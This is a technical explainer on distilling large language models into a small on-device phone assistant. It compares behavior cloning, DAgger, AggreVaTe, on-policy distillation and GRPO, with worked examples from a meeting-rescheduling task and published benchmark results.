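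A developer who can read the teacher's token probabilities can mix a small share of them into the student's during training. This removes the extreme cases and keeps the ratio roughly proportional to length. No method that adds up a separate loss for each token can do better in general. Comparing candidate students on whole demonstrations would keep the ratio constant, but it requires searching, for every candidate, for the rival that beats it by the most, which takes far too much computation for a large model.

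Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified family of language models, no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the dependence on length, provided that a standard assumption from cryptography holds. More computation can bring a partial improvement. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the ratio by any fixed number, but the computation rises steeply as that number grows.

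### Which case fits a phone assistant?

Rohatgi and colleagues give training a weak student on a powerful teacher's output as an example of misspecification. A phone assistant is almost certainly a case of this at the level of text, because a model with 3 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, can't reproduce every token probability of a model many times its size.

Whether a small student model can copy its teacher's actions depends on the task. A script that always searches for the event, opens it, reads the calendars and picks the first free slot follows a few simple rules, which a 3-billion-parameter model can probably represent. The same student may be unable to copy a large model that chooses the slot by weighing the invitees' habits and the tone of last week's emails. Even a big enough student can't match the decisions of a teacher that had information the student lacks, such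 as the user's whole mailbox.

Adding demonstrations can help developers see why a student model makes mistakes. If its error keeps falling, the student mostly lacked data. If the error levels off well above the teacher's, either the student is too limited or the demonstrations don't cover the situations in which it fails.

Findings from robotics about copying errors don't apply directly to language models. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that these errors can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous, such as forces or steering angles, even in a physically stable system. But a language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as milder when situations and actions are discrete.

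Task length should therefore do little harm when a developer teaches one narrow, scripted skill. It matters more when a developer copies a frontier model across many apps, which gives that developer more reason to correct the student in the situations it actually reaches.

### DAgger: labeling the student's own situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method for doing this is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

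1. The teacher performs the tasks, and the student trains on these demonstrations.
2. The student attempts more tasks with some help. At each step the teacher acts with probability β and the student acts otherwise.
3. For every situation reached in these attempts, the teacher states what it would do. The developer records this label even if the student acted and did something else.
4. The new labels join all the earlier ones, and the student trains on the whole collection.
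5. The developer lowers β and repeats from step 2, then keeps whichever version of the student does best in testing.

Suppose there are two budget meetings on Thursday and the student opens the wrong one. If the teacher always opens the right one, the training data for behavior cloning never includes this situation. In DAgger, the teacher labels it "go back and open the other event", so the student learns to recover from the mistake as well as avoid it.

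The bound for DAgger depends on how much a mistake costs. Let u be the largest number of bad steps that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the student's error rate in its own situations. Imagine an attempt in which the student acts for the first few steps and the teacher does the rest. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the two disagree at that step, which happens with probability ε, and then it adds at most u. Going from an attempt by the teacher alone to one by the student alone takes T such moves, so:

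expected extra bad steps ≤ u · T · ε

With an error rate of 1% and u = 2, a 100-step task has at most 2 extra bad steps, compared with up to 37 with behavior cloning. DAgger reaches this bound, apart from a small constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

The bound is linear in T only if mistakes are recoverable. Opening the wrong event takes a step or two to fix, but a message that gives twelve people the wrong time can't be unsent, and a correction may arrive after someone has already rearranged their day. If a single error can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T and the bound becomes quadratic again. Asking for confirmation before step 8 lowers u in a way that no training method can.

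The error rate ε also stays above some minimum if the student is too small to learn the teacher's corrections, however many labels it gets. Rohatgi and colleagues' limit on token-by-token losses also applies to some interactive methods.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a human expert supplied the correct steering. With behavior cloning, training on more of the expert's laps did not improve the student, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to get back from the edge of the track. With DAgger, the student no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. The student was a linear function of the screen pixels, which almost certainly could not represent a human driver exactly, so the result fits the misspecified case.

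In *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned student often got stuck pressed against an obstacle because it had no example of how to get free. DAgger students reached those positions during training and learned to jump out of them. They got slightly further when the teacher's share of the actions halved each round than when the student had full control from the second round on (3,030 versus 2,980 units of distance, on levels about 4,250 long). A student given full control that early filled the dataset with scenes of Mario stuck in the same place.

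The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the student read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess to help identify the next letter. Character accuracy rose from 83.6% with behavior cloning to 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong letter changes only a small part of the student's next input, so the student had less to recover from.

Foster and colleagues' theory limits the benefit of corrections, but they also constructed cases in which corrections help a great deal. In one, the teacher's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a wrong first action is simple to fix. A student that learns only from demonstrations has to master the pattern, while a DAgger student can choose badly at first and correct the mistake at the second step. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but calendar searches may be a little like this, because the teacher's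 search words are hard to predict, whereas trying again after finding nothing is easy.

### Letting the teacher finish

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that a student learning to drive near a cliff may therefore learn to drive off it, because once the car is over the edge the teacher's advice is always to keep going straight, which is very easy to copy. Similarly, a phone assistant that immediately deletes the budget meeting may leave the teacher with nothing to do except apologize, and an apology is easier to imitate than scheduling.

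An alternative, AggreVaTe (short for "Aggregate Values to Imitate"), measures how serious each mistake is. The student works on a task up to a randomly chosen step and tries an action, then the teacher takes over and finishes. The developer records the total penalty from that step on, and the student trains to choose actions with a low total. If the student changes the event without checking when people are free, the teacher needs a few extra steps to find a better slot. If it deletes the event, the teacher has to rebuild it and invite everyone again. The student learns that the second mistake is worse, which neither behavior cloning nor DAgger would teach it.

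This information takes a lot of work to collect, because the teacher has to finish a whole task to produce a single number. AggreVaTe can also mislead a student that is much weaker than its teacher. Ross and Bagnell describe a short road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. The teacher drives the short road without trouble, so its recorded results make that road look best. A student that can't steer as precisely takes the short road and falls, even though it could have managed the long one. Similarly, a large model might update the event and all its invitees in one complicated command, where a small model would do better with several simple ones.

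Recent work on language-model agents uses the same handover without the cost estimates. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a student begin fixing a software bug, then switched to a stronger model at a random turn, up to the 30th. They kept an attempt only if the final code passed its tests, and trained the student only on the stronger model's part. They chose this over standard DAgger partly because tests can verify a finished attempt but can't easily verify a single suggested action partway through.

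They found that the student's attempts drifted further from the stronger model's as the attempts went on. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, their method improved on plain imitation by a relative 14% for a student with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. The comparison at the larger size is less clear, because their model solved 40.0% of the bugs and an earlier imitation-trained model solved 36.4% when they reran it, but its developers had reported 40.2%.

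Lauffer and colleagues also found that even some attempts that passed the tests contained long stretches in which the student read file after file to no purpose, and that training on these attempts severely damaged performance. They discarded any attempt with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.

### DAgger with 4- and 8-billion-parameter agents

The most direct test of DAgger on small language models comes from Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. They trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters to repair software on 2,338 tasks, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. At each turn of an attempt, either the teacher or the student was chosen at random to act, and the teacher supplied a label in both cases.

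They compared this with behavior cloning, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, and with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores each token the student writes. They also tried a version in which the student starts and the teacher finishes. They call it "AggreVaTe-style", although it copies the teacher's actions and doesn't learn their costs. The students solved these percentages of SWE-bench Verified:

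| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Behavior cloning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

On a test of 466 tasks, DAgger beat on-policy distillation, the strongest established method, by 3.9 points (about 18 tasks) at the smaller size and 3.6 points (about 17 tasks) at the larger. Each score could vary by roughly 2 points either way by chance, so one such lead is suggestive and two in the same direction are more convincing. The separate set of 100 held-out tasks adds little evidence at the smaller size, where DAgger solved 17 and on-policy distillation solved 16.

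The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker because GRPO trained on a different set of only 293 tasks. The behavior cloning students also had less training data than the DAgger students. Their teacher attempted all 2,338 tasks, but they trained only on the 684 attempts that passed the tests, while DAgger used every attempt that ended with a valid submission. To account for this, Li and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples. At the largest number, the 4-billion-parameter DAgger student solved 26 of 100 SWE-bench tasks and the cloned student solved 19.

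One experiment tested for covariate shift directly by measuring each 4-billion-parameter student's reverse KL divergence from the teacher as the student worked on 100 tasks. The cloned student's divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to 0.126 even though the student was still training on the teacher's work. The DAgger student's divergence stayed near 0.10. This is good evidence that cloning alone let the student drift from the teacher in situations the student itself had created. However, the divergence measures agreement with the teacher, and a student can disagree with its teacher and still fix the bug.

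The gain came mostly from better repairs. The cloned student and the DAgger student each submitted a solution to about 98% of tasks, up from 52% before training. A language model sorted the failed submissions, and the share with syntax or runtime errors was 20.3% after cloning and 15.9% after DAgger.

Li and colleagues' procedure differs from the original in two ways that matter for the theory. The teacher's share of the turns started at 100% and never fell below 60%, whereas the linear bound requires it to shrink toward zero. At a 60% share, the student takes five turns in a row only about 1% of the time, so it rarely goes far off course before the teacher steps in. They also trained on a fresh batch in each round instead of pooling all the rounds. The method's success therefore doesn't confirm the 2010 bound. It may instead show that small models learn best when the teacher quickly corrects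 their mistakes, which would also explain why the version that let the student take many turns in a row did less well.

DAgger requires the teacher to label every turn. Li and colleagues ran five rounds of 512 attempts. If each attempt took 40 turns, about where their students usually stopped, the teacher had to produce about 102,000 actions. Behavior cloning on all 2,338 tasks would take nearly as many, about 94,000 at the same length. The main difference is that DAgger needs the teacher available throughout training and needs new labels whenever the student changes, while a set of demonstrations can serve many students. DAgger works with a closed model as the teacher because it uses only the teacher's written actions. A human teacher would need about 57 hours to label the same number of attempts at the eight-step meeting task, assuming ten seconds for each of about 20,000 labels.

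Software repair also differs from phone use in ways that could change the result. An agent that breaks code can restore the file and rerun the tests, but someone who receives a wrong message from a phone assistant may act on it before the assistant can send a correction. Repairs can take up to 100 turns in this setup, which leaves more room for errors to compound than eight steps do. Li and colleagues say that other kinds of task need testing.

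The closest evidence from phones is He and colleagues' recovery stage, which corrected the student only when it was stuck in a loop and so needed far fewer labels than correcting every turn. It added 3.5 points on MobileGym, while DAgger improved on cloning by 4.4 and 6.4 points in software repair. Some of the 3.5 points may have come from the stronger second teacher rather than from correcting the student where it got stuck.

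## What changes when the teacher scores every token the assistant writes?

In DAgger, the teacher writes one corrected action for each situation the student reaches. On-policy distillation also uses the student's own attempts, but the teacher scores every token in them and writes no corrections. A 20-token command therefore gets 20 scores.

### The algorithm

Thinking Machines' version repeats four steps:

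1. The student attempts a task, such as moving the budget meeting in a simulated calendar. The training program records the probability the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the same text and computes the probability it would have given to each of those tokens at the same point.
3. For each token, the program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The result is the token's advantage, the reinforcement learning term for how much better or worse an action is than a baseline.
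4. The optimizer makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size. The student then makes new attempts.

As a formula, the advantage of token y_t, written in situation s_t, is:

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t | s_t) − log π_student(y_t | s_t)

Both models read the calendar's replies, but those tokens get no score because the student didn't write them. The program can also train on unfinished attempts, since a token's score doesn't depend on how the task ends. Much reinforcement learning code already penalizes a model for drifting from a reference model. Thinking Machines implemented on-policy distillation by changing one line of such code to replace the reference model with the teacher.

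Suppose the student is about to write the first token of a command at step 4 of the meeting task. "Update" would change the event at once, "find" would look up the invitees' free times, and "open" would reread the event.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage | Contribution to reverse KL | Contribution to forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| update | 0.6 | 0.05 | −2.49 | 1.491 | −0.124 |
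| find | 0.3 | 0.9 | +1.10 | −0.330 | 0.989 |
| open | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.69 | 0.069 | −0.035 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 1.23 | 0.83 |

The student most often writes "update", which scores −2.49. This score lowers the probability of "update" but doesn't identify "find" as the better choice. The other tokens gain probability according to how likely they already were under the student, so here "find" gains more than "open". When the student writes "find", its score of +1.10 raises its probability directly.

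Averaged over many attempts, these updates reduce the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher. The average advantage is −1.23, the negative of the reverse KL. With a step size of 1 on the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, the average change would lower the probability of "update" from 0.6 to about 0.29 and raise that of "find" from 0.3 to about 0.61. The probability of "open" would rise slightly, to 0.11, because its advantage is above average, though still negative.

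### Which mistakes each divergence punishes

In the example, most of the reverse KL comes from "update", which has a high probability under the student and a low one under the teacher. Most of the forward KL comes from "find", for which the opposite is true. If the student could match the teacher exactly and trained for long enough, both divergences would reach zero and the choice between them wouldn't matter. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these conditions rarely hold for language models, especially when the student is much smaller than its teacher.

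The choice matters more when the student can't fully match the teacher. Suppose the teacher has two good ways to announce the new time, either one group message or a separate message to each invitee. A small student can learn just one of these or try to learn both, in which case it often mixes them and sends people the news twice.

| | Group message | Separate messages | Both at once | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
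|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Student that settles on one | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Student that keeps both | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Forward KL favors the second student because it covers everything the teacher does, even though its output is bad 30% of the time. This is called mode-covering behavior (a mode is a peak in a distribution, here one of the two good methods). Reverse KL favors the first student, which has dropped a good method but rarely does anything the teacher wouldn't. This mode-seeking behavior is usually the better compromise for an assistant that has to send one correct message. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) made the same argument for language models in general in *MiniLLM*, reasoning that a small student can't express all of a large model's variety.

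The drawback is less varied output. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) found that output diversity fell as they moved from forward KL toward reverse KL, and that the best divergence depended on the task.

Developers can choose the divergence separately from who writes the text, although they often change both together. Song and Zheng describe experiments on artificial lookup tasks that varied the two independently. The student learned more facts with forward KL, whoever wrote the text, and training on its own text improved its multistep answers with either divergence. A phone assistant gets most of its facts from the calendar and mainly needs to carry out steps reliably, which favors training on its own attempts.

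Plans for later training can also affect the choice between forward and reverse KL. In another study that Song and Zheng cover, reverse KL gave better results right after distillation, but forward KL was ahead on 14 of 20 tasks after the students also went through reinforcement learning.

### From 2023 to the training pipelines of 2026

The two 2023 papers introduced different versions of the method. Agarwal and colleagues drew on DAgger and treated the teacher's probabilities as expert labels on text the student had written. Each training step used either the student's text or a fixed dataset, chosen at random with an adjustable probability. They trained students with 77 to 800 million parameters from a teacher with about 3 billion. Students trained only on their own text improved 2.1 times as much as with older distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and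 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. These results used forward KL or a measure close to it, so they are evidence for training on the student's own text but not for reverse KL.

Gu and colleagues minimized reverse KL over whole answers and credited each token with the scores of all the tokens after it. As a result, the student drifted toward empty answers because short ones scored better, and small students sometimes wrote repeated phrases to which the teacher gave high probability. Gu and colleagues corrected for length and drew each token of the training text from a mixture of the teacher's probabilities (20% weight) and the student's (80%).

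Alibaba brought on-policy distillation into a large-scale training pipeline in 2025 with its Qwen3 models. After supervised training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised this score to 67.6%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% with much less computation. Thinking Machines later used the method to raise its own student's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps.

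In March 2026, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) described on-policy distillation as increasingly common in the later stages of training, and listed MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models that use it or a close variant. Many of these developers now train several specialists and distill them into a single student, instead of shrinking one large model. Song and Zheng report that DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten specialists, which scored the whole vocabulary at each position and not just the token written. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash on the specialists' scores combined with rewards for correct results. Nemotron-Cascade 2 learned from earlier versions of itself to recover skills that had weakened during reinforcement learning.

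A similar design suits an assistant that must read screens as well as text. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) uses text teachers to score the student's planning, its choice of tools and the details it fills in, and vision teachers to score decisions that depend on an image. The finished agent runs without the teachers.

Better scores after distillation don't prove that the student learned from the teacher's judgment. Song and Zheng describe an experiment that trained the student only on the 20% of its tokens to which it had given the lowest probability. This worked as well as ordinary on-policy distillation. Replacing the teacher's advantages on those tokens with one fixed negative number worked about as well, so in that setup the benefit could have come from discouraging unlikely tokens. The experiment tested only the version that scores the written token, and its result may not hold for whole-vocabulary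 scoring or much larger students. Developers can check their own setup by running the same training with a constant in place of the teacher's advantages and seeing how much of the gain remains.

### Both imitation and reinforcement learning

On-policy distillation is imitation in its goal, because the student does best by matching the teacher exactly, whether or not the teacher is right. Its procedure is that of reinforcement learning, with a score for each token. The average update has the standard reinforcement learning form, where ∇ log π_student is the change in weights that would make the token more probable:

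average of Σ A_t · ∇ log π_student(y_t | s_t), over the student's own attempts

Fu and colleagues explain the connection another way. Minimizing the reverse KL over whole answers is the same as maximizing the teacher's log-probability for the student's answer plus the student's entropy. The log-probability term rewards the student for writing what the teacher would write, and the entropy term rewards variety, which keeps the student from always giving the teacher's most likely answer.

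In February 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, related the method to the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. That form maximizes a reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, which keeps the student from changing too much. They started with the quantity that on-policy distillation maximizes, then added and subtracted the log-probability from a reference model:

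log π_teacher − log π_student = (log π_teacher − log π_ref) − (log π_student − log π_ref)

Averaged over the student's answers, the second bracket is the KL divergence from student to reference. The first bracket acts as the reward, so the student maximizes:

average of log(π_teacher / π_ref) − KL(π_student ‖ π_ref)

On-policy distillation is therefore a special case of KL-constrained reinforcement learning in which β is 1. It is "dense" because every token has its own reward, whereas a reward for a correctly moved meeting arrives only at the end. The reference can be any model, because it cancels out.

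If the reference is the student before training, the rewards in the earlier example are the advantages in the table (−2.49, +1.10 and −0.69). These rewards stay fixed during training, while the KL penalty grows as the student moves away from its starting point. The rewards and the penalty balance when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

This form suggests a setting that ordinary distillation lacks. Yang and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor λ, which changes the student's best policy to:

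π_student ∝ π_teacher^λ · π_ref^(1−λ)

When λ is 1, the student is trained to match the teacher. When λ is 0.5, the target is between the student's starting policy and the teacher's, which would give "find" a probability of about 0.68. When λ is 1.25, the target is past the teacher in the same direction, and the probability of "find" rises to 0.945, compared with the teacher's 0.9. Going past the teacher helps only if the teacher's differences from the starting policy are improvements.

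Yang and colleagues tested this with 4-billion-parameter specialists, which they made by applying reinforcement learning to the student itself, and with a separate 30-billion-parameter teacher. The figures are average scores in percent on four mathematics competitions or three coding tests:

| Student and teacher | Student before | Standard distillation | Reward × 1.25 | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
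| 4B student, 4B math specialist | 15.4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| 4B student, 4B coding specialist | 52.4 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 61.2 |
| 4B student, 30B teacher, math | 15.4 | 42.6 | 45.3 | 59.7 |
| 1.7B student, 30B teacher, math | 8.8 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 59.7 |

The scaled reward beat standard distillation in every row and took the student slightly past teachers of its own size, by 2.0 and 0.9 points. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning improved the math specialist only to 46.9%, so the student wasn't merely benefiting from a teacher that had stopped training early. A factor of 1.5 made training unstable and lowered scores, probably because the student was optimizing for tokens on which the two models differed by accident. Answers also grew longer as the factor rose, which is a disadvantage on a phone.

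Every student scored far below the 30-billion-parameter teacher. With standard distillation, the larger student reached 71% of the teacher's score and the smaller one 39%, so the student's size mattered far more than the scaling factor. The phone assistant, at 3 billion parameters, is between the two students in size.

When the teacher is larger than the student, the difference between them reflects their general abilities as well as what the teacher learned in its final training. Yang and colleagues therefore tried using the teacher's version from before reinforcement learning as the reference. This further improved results for a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, but few developers outside the company that built a teacher have access to its earlier versions.

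### When the student rarely writes the right token

On-policy distillation can teach only from what the student writes. If the student gave "find" a probability of 0.001, it would write "find" about once in a thousand attempts. The other attempts would lower the probability of "update" and "open", but almost none of that lost probability would go to "find".

Scoring the whole vocabulary doesn't solve this, because reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability. If the student gave "update" a probability of 0.899, "open" 0.1 and "find" 0.001, the average upward push on the raw score for "find" would be about 0.009 under reverse KL and 0.9 under forward KL, almost a hundred times as strong. In the original example, where the student gave "find" 0.3, the pushes are similar, at 0.7 under reverse KL and 0.6 under forward KL.

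Developers therefore usually begin with behavior cloning, which minimizes forward KL, and switch to on-policy distillation once the student writes the right tokens at least occasionally. Agarwal and colleagues and Thinking Machines both started with students that had already gone through supervised training and could write adequately. A modest set of demonstrations could teach the meeting assistant which commands exist and how to write them.

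A second remedy is to add the missing tokens during distillation. Song and Zheng describe AOPD, which trains the student toward the teacher's most probable alternatives whenever the token the student wrote gets a zero or negative score. Another method, TGPO, supplies the teacher's top choice at every position and phases this out as reward training proceeds.

A student that fails most tasks can still learn, as long as its individual tokens are reasonable. If all its attempts at a task earn a reward of 0, reinforcement learning that compares them provides no training signal, but the teacher's scores still differ from token to token. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, ordinary on-policy distillation raised the share of tasks a 3-billion-parameter student completed from 8% to 66%.

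Long failed attempts are less useful because the teacher's scores can become unreliable after many student mistakes. A method called TCOD limits this problem by having the student control only a short stretch of each task at first, then lengthening that stretch during training. With the same ALFWorld student, the version of TCOD that worked better on these tasks raised the success rate from 66% to 81%.

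### When the teacher supplies only text

The standard algorithm doesn't work with closed teacher models that don't expose their token probabilities. The substitutes take the reward from a checklist or from a judge model that tells the teacher's answers from the student's. Song and Zheng describe two systems with such a judge, GAD and PRISM. In both, the judge keeps learning as the student improves, so the student can't succeed just by learning to satisfy a fixed judge.

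These substitutes give each answer a single score, which doesn't identify the part that was wrong. PRISM's immediate gains were limited, but its 4- and 8-billion-parameter students later improved more from reinforcement learning.

Open teachers can have a similar problem if they split text into different tokens than the student does. Some researchers convert the teacher's probabilities from tokens to bytes, the smaller units that both vocabularies share. Song and Zheng note that in one coding experiment the conversion ruined the student's indentation until the researchers left whitespace out of the scoring.

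### From the next token to a whole step

In Thinking Machines' algorithm, each token's score reflects only the teacher's rating of that token, regardless of what follows. In their example, a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, the student treated the problem as arithmetic and failed to account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

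This usually penalizes the right decision. But suppose two events have similar titles and the student opens the wrong one. The teacher may rate that choice almost as highly as its own and give it −0.1. Two decisions later, the student is working with the wrong list of invitees and gets −2. With no credit for later scores, opening the event keeps its −0.1. With full credit, it would get −2.1, and if the credit halved with each decision, it would get −0.6.

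Gu and colleagues' original version gave each token full credit for the scores of later tokens, which is closer to the mathematical goal but makes each token's score much noisier. Thinking Machines tried counting later tokens and saw no improvement. In a study that Song and Zheng cover, full credit made training unstable, and partial credit performed better.

Changing how scores spread backward still doesn't give the student a complete correction. Once the student has written "update", the teacher's next probabilities are for continuing an update command, so the student never sees the full command for finding free times. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this by having the teacher write whole steps. After the student finishes its attempt without interruption, the teacher writes the step it would have taken in each situation where the student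 began one. The program never executes these steps, but the student trains to predict them with the same loss as in behavior cloning.

On the meeting task, the teacher would write eight short steps for an eight-step attempt. It could write them all at once, without waiting for the calendar, and it could be a closed model because the method uses only text. The method is close to DAgger with the student in control throughout, except that each batch of corrections is new and isn't added to a growing dataset. It becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answer if a "step" is the entire answer, and an estimate of forward KL on the student's own text if a step is a single token.

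Sun and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld with a 3-billion-parameter student, the same size as the meeting assistant, and a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| Method | Seen (140 tasks) | Unseen (134 tasks) | Hard (121 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 7.86 | 2.24 | 0.83 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.14 | 25.37 | 4.96 |
| On-policy distillation | 65.72 | 60.45 | 10.74 |
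| Step-level distillation | 84.29 | 82.09 | 10.74 |
| Teacher | 85.71 | 76.87 | 6.61 |

Step-level distillation completed 26 more of the seen tasks than ordinary on-policy distillation and 29 more of the unseen ones. It also took about 11 or 12 actions per task on these sets, compared with 15 or 16 for the ordinary method. These gaps are too large to be chance, but Sun and colleagues took every row except their own from the TCOD paper, so differences in training may explain part of them. On the hard tasks, the teacher completed only 8 of 121, so it could offer little useful guidance, and both methods completed 13.

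Sun and colleagues tested both methods themselves on the same questions from the four mathematics competitions. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 57.7% with step-level distillation and 47.7% with ordinary on-policy distillation. They list the teacher's score as 46.0%, but they took that figure from Yang and colleagues, who limited answers to half the length, so it doesn't show how far the student surpassed its teacher.

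The 10-point gain may not come entirely from teaching in whole steps. When the teacher wrote the steps, it always chose its most probable next token, whereas ordinary distillation trains the student to match all the teacher's probabilities, including those of less likely tokens. In the tests, the models sampled their tokens according to their probabilities, which favors a student that has learned only the teacher's first choices. A comparison in which the teacher also sampled its steps would show how much of the gain this explains.

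## How can an assistant learn from rewards that a teacher helps to set?

On-policy distillation trains the student to match its teacher, whereas a reward for results depends only on the outcome. If the task is to move a meeting, the reward depends on whether the right meeting moved and the invitees know about it, so the student can learn a method that suits a small model better than the teacher's. But the student receives only one number for an attempt of several hundred tokens. A teacher can partly make up for this by showing the student enough to succeed occasionally, by judging attempts or the steps within them, or by providing demonstrations from which an algorithm infers a reward.

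### Comparing eight attempts

The method that most recent phone agents use is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The student attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares the rewards. Every token in attempt i gets the same advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the student tries the meeting task eight times and succeeds once, for a reward of 1, while the other attempts earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. Other results give:

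| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The update has the same policy-gradient form as on-policy distillation, but with one advantage for the whole attempt in place of a separate score for each token:

change in weights ∝ average of A_i · ∇ log π_student(y_t | s_t), over all attempts and tokens

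A failed attempt may contain seven good steps and one bad one, and this update makes all eight steps less probable. Comparing attempts corrects much of this error. Suppose a group has eight attempts of equal length, and all of them begin by searching the calendar. The pushes on that step add up to zero, because the +2.65 from the one successful attempt cancels the −0.38 from each of the seven failures. If the successful attempt and two of the failures looked up the invitees' free times at step 4, that action gets a total of +1.89. The other five attempts changed the event at once, and that action gets −1.89. But if only the successful attempt happened to open the event twice, that pointless action gets the full +2.65, and such accidents average out only over many more groups.

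Earlier methods used a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt should go. The critic is typically as large as the student, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO saves memory by using the group's mean reward instead of a critic. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO needs many more attempts per task, because it calculates an attempt's advantage only by comparing it with the others in its group.

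GRPO also keeps the student from changing too fast in two ways. The first is to compare each token's current probability with its probability when the student wrote it. With a typical limit of 20%, if a token in a successful attempt started at 0.3, this part of the training objective gives no incentive to raise its probability above 0.36. The second is the usual KL penalty, which normally uses the student from before reinforcement learning as the reference model.

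### Why demonstrations usually come first

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from them. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups contain both, so the student makes about 1,000 attempts for each group it can learn from. The share of such groups rises to 8% at a success rate of 1%, 57% at 10%, and 98% at 40%. A modest number of demonstrations can therefore greatly reduce the number of attempts needed by raising the initial success rate. In this approach, called a warm start, the developer first minimizes the behavior cloning loss, then uses the resulting student as both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference model.

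The closest test to the meeting assistant comes from Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecAgent*, who trained a 3-billion-parameter phone agent for Chinese apps. Their reward didn't even require a finished task. At each step of a recorded demonstration, the student earned 0.5 for output in the right format and 1 for an action that matched the recording. Reinforcement learning on the untrained model still failed to converge, but it worked after the model had copied just 1,000 steps. They tested the results on 390 recorded tasks, counting a task as correct only if every action was:

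| Training | Steps correct | Tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the full dataset | 94.8% | 72.8% |
| Copying 1,000 steps, then reinforcement learning | 95.2% | 75.9% |
| Copying the full dataset, then reinforcement learning | 96.4% | 80.0% |

Because the tasks average 6.6 steps, a gain of 1.6 points per step became a gain of 7.2 points per task. Starting from a thorough set of demonstrations also worked better than starting from a minimal one.

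Reinforcement learning also helped on three of the four apps that Xie and colleagues left out of the training data. On the social app Rednote, for example, it raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 54.5% to 80.0%. On the video app Bilibili, the share stayed at 45.8%, but adding demonstrations from the missing apps raised it to 79.2% with copying alone. Xie and colleagues attribute such gains to operations specific to one app, such as posting a comment that scrolls across a Bilibili video, which a student can't work out from general knowledge.

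A student can also be too consistent for group comparison, since eight identical attempts have identical results. *UI-Mate* (2026), a Tencent report on agents that operate desktop computers, found that letting the agent reread its reasoning from earlier steps during reinforcement learning made it more certain of each choice. This reduced the variety of its attempts and lowered its final performance. Letting it reread its reasoning only during testing improved its scores by 2 to 3 points.

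### Judging finished attempts

For a calendar task, a short program can often judge the result by comparing the calendar and outbox before and after the attempt. Many tasks have no such check, and a teacher model can then act as the judge. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileRL*, had 1,103 practice tasks of this kind, and built a judge for them as follows:

1. Models of medium ability attempted the tasks several times.
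2. Strong commercial models read the task, the list of actions and an image combining all the screenshots. They wrote out their reasoning and scored each attempt 1 or 0.
3. The majority of three scores became the label.
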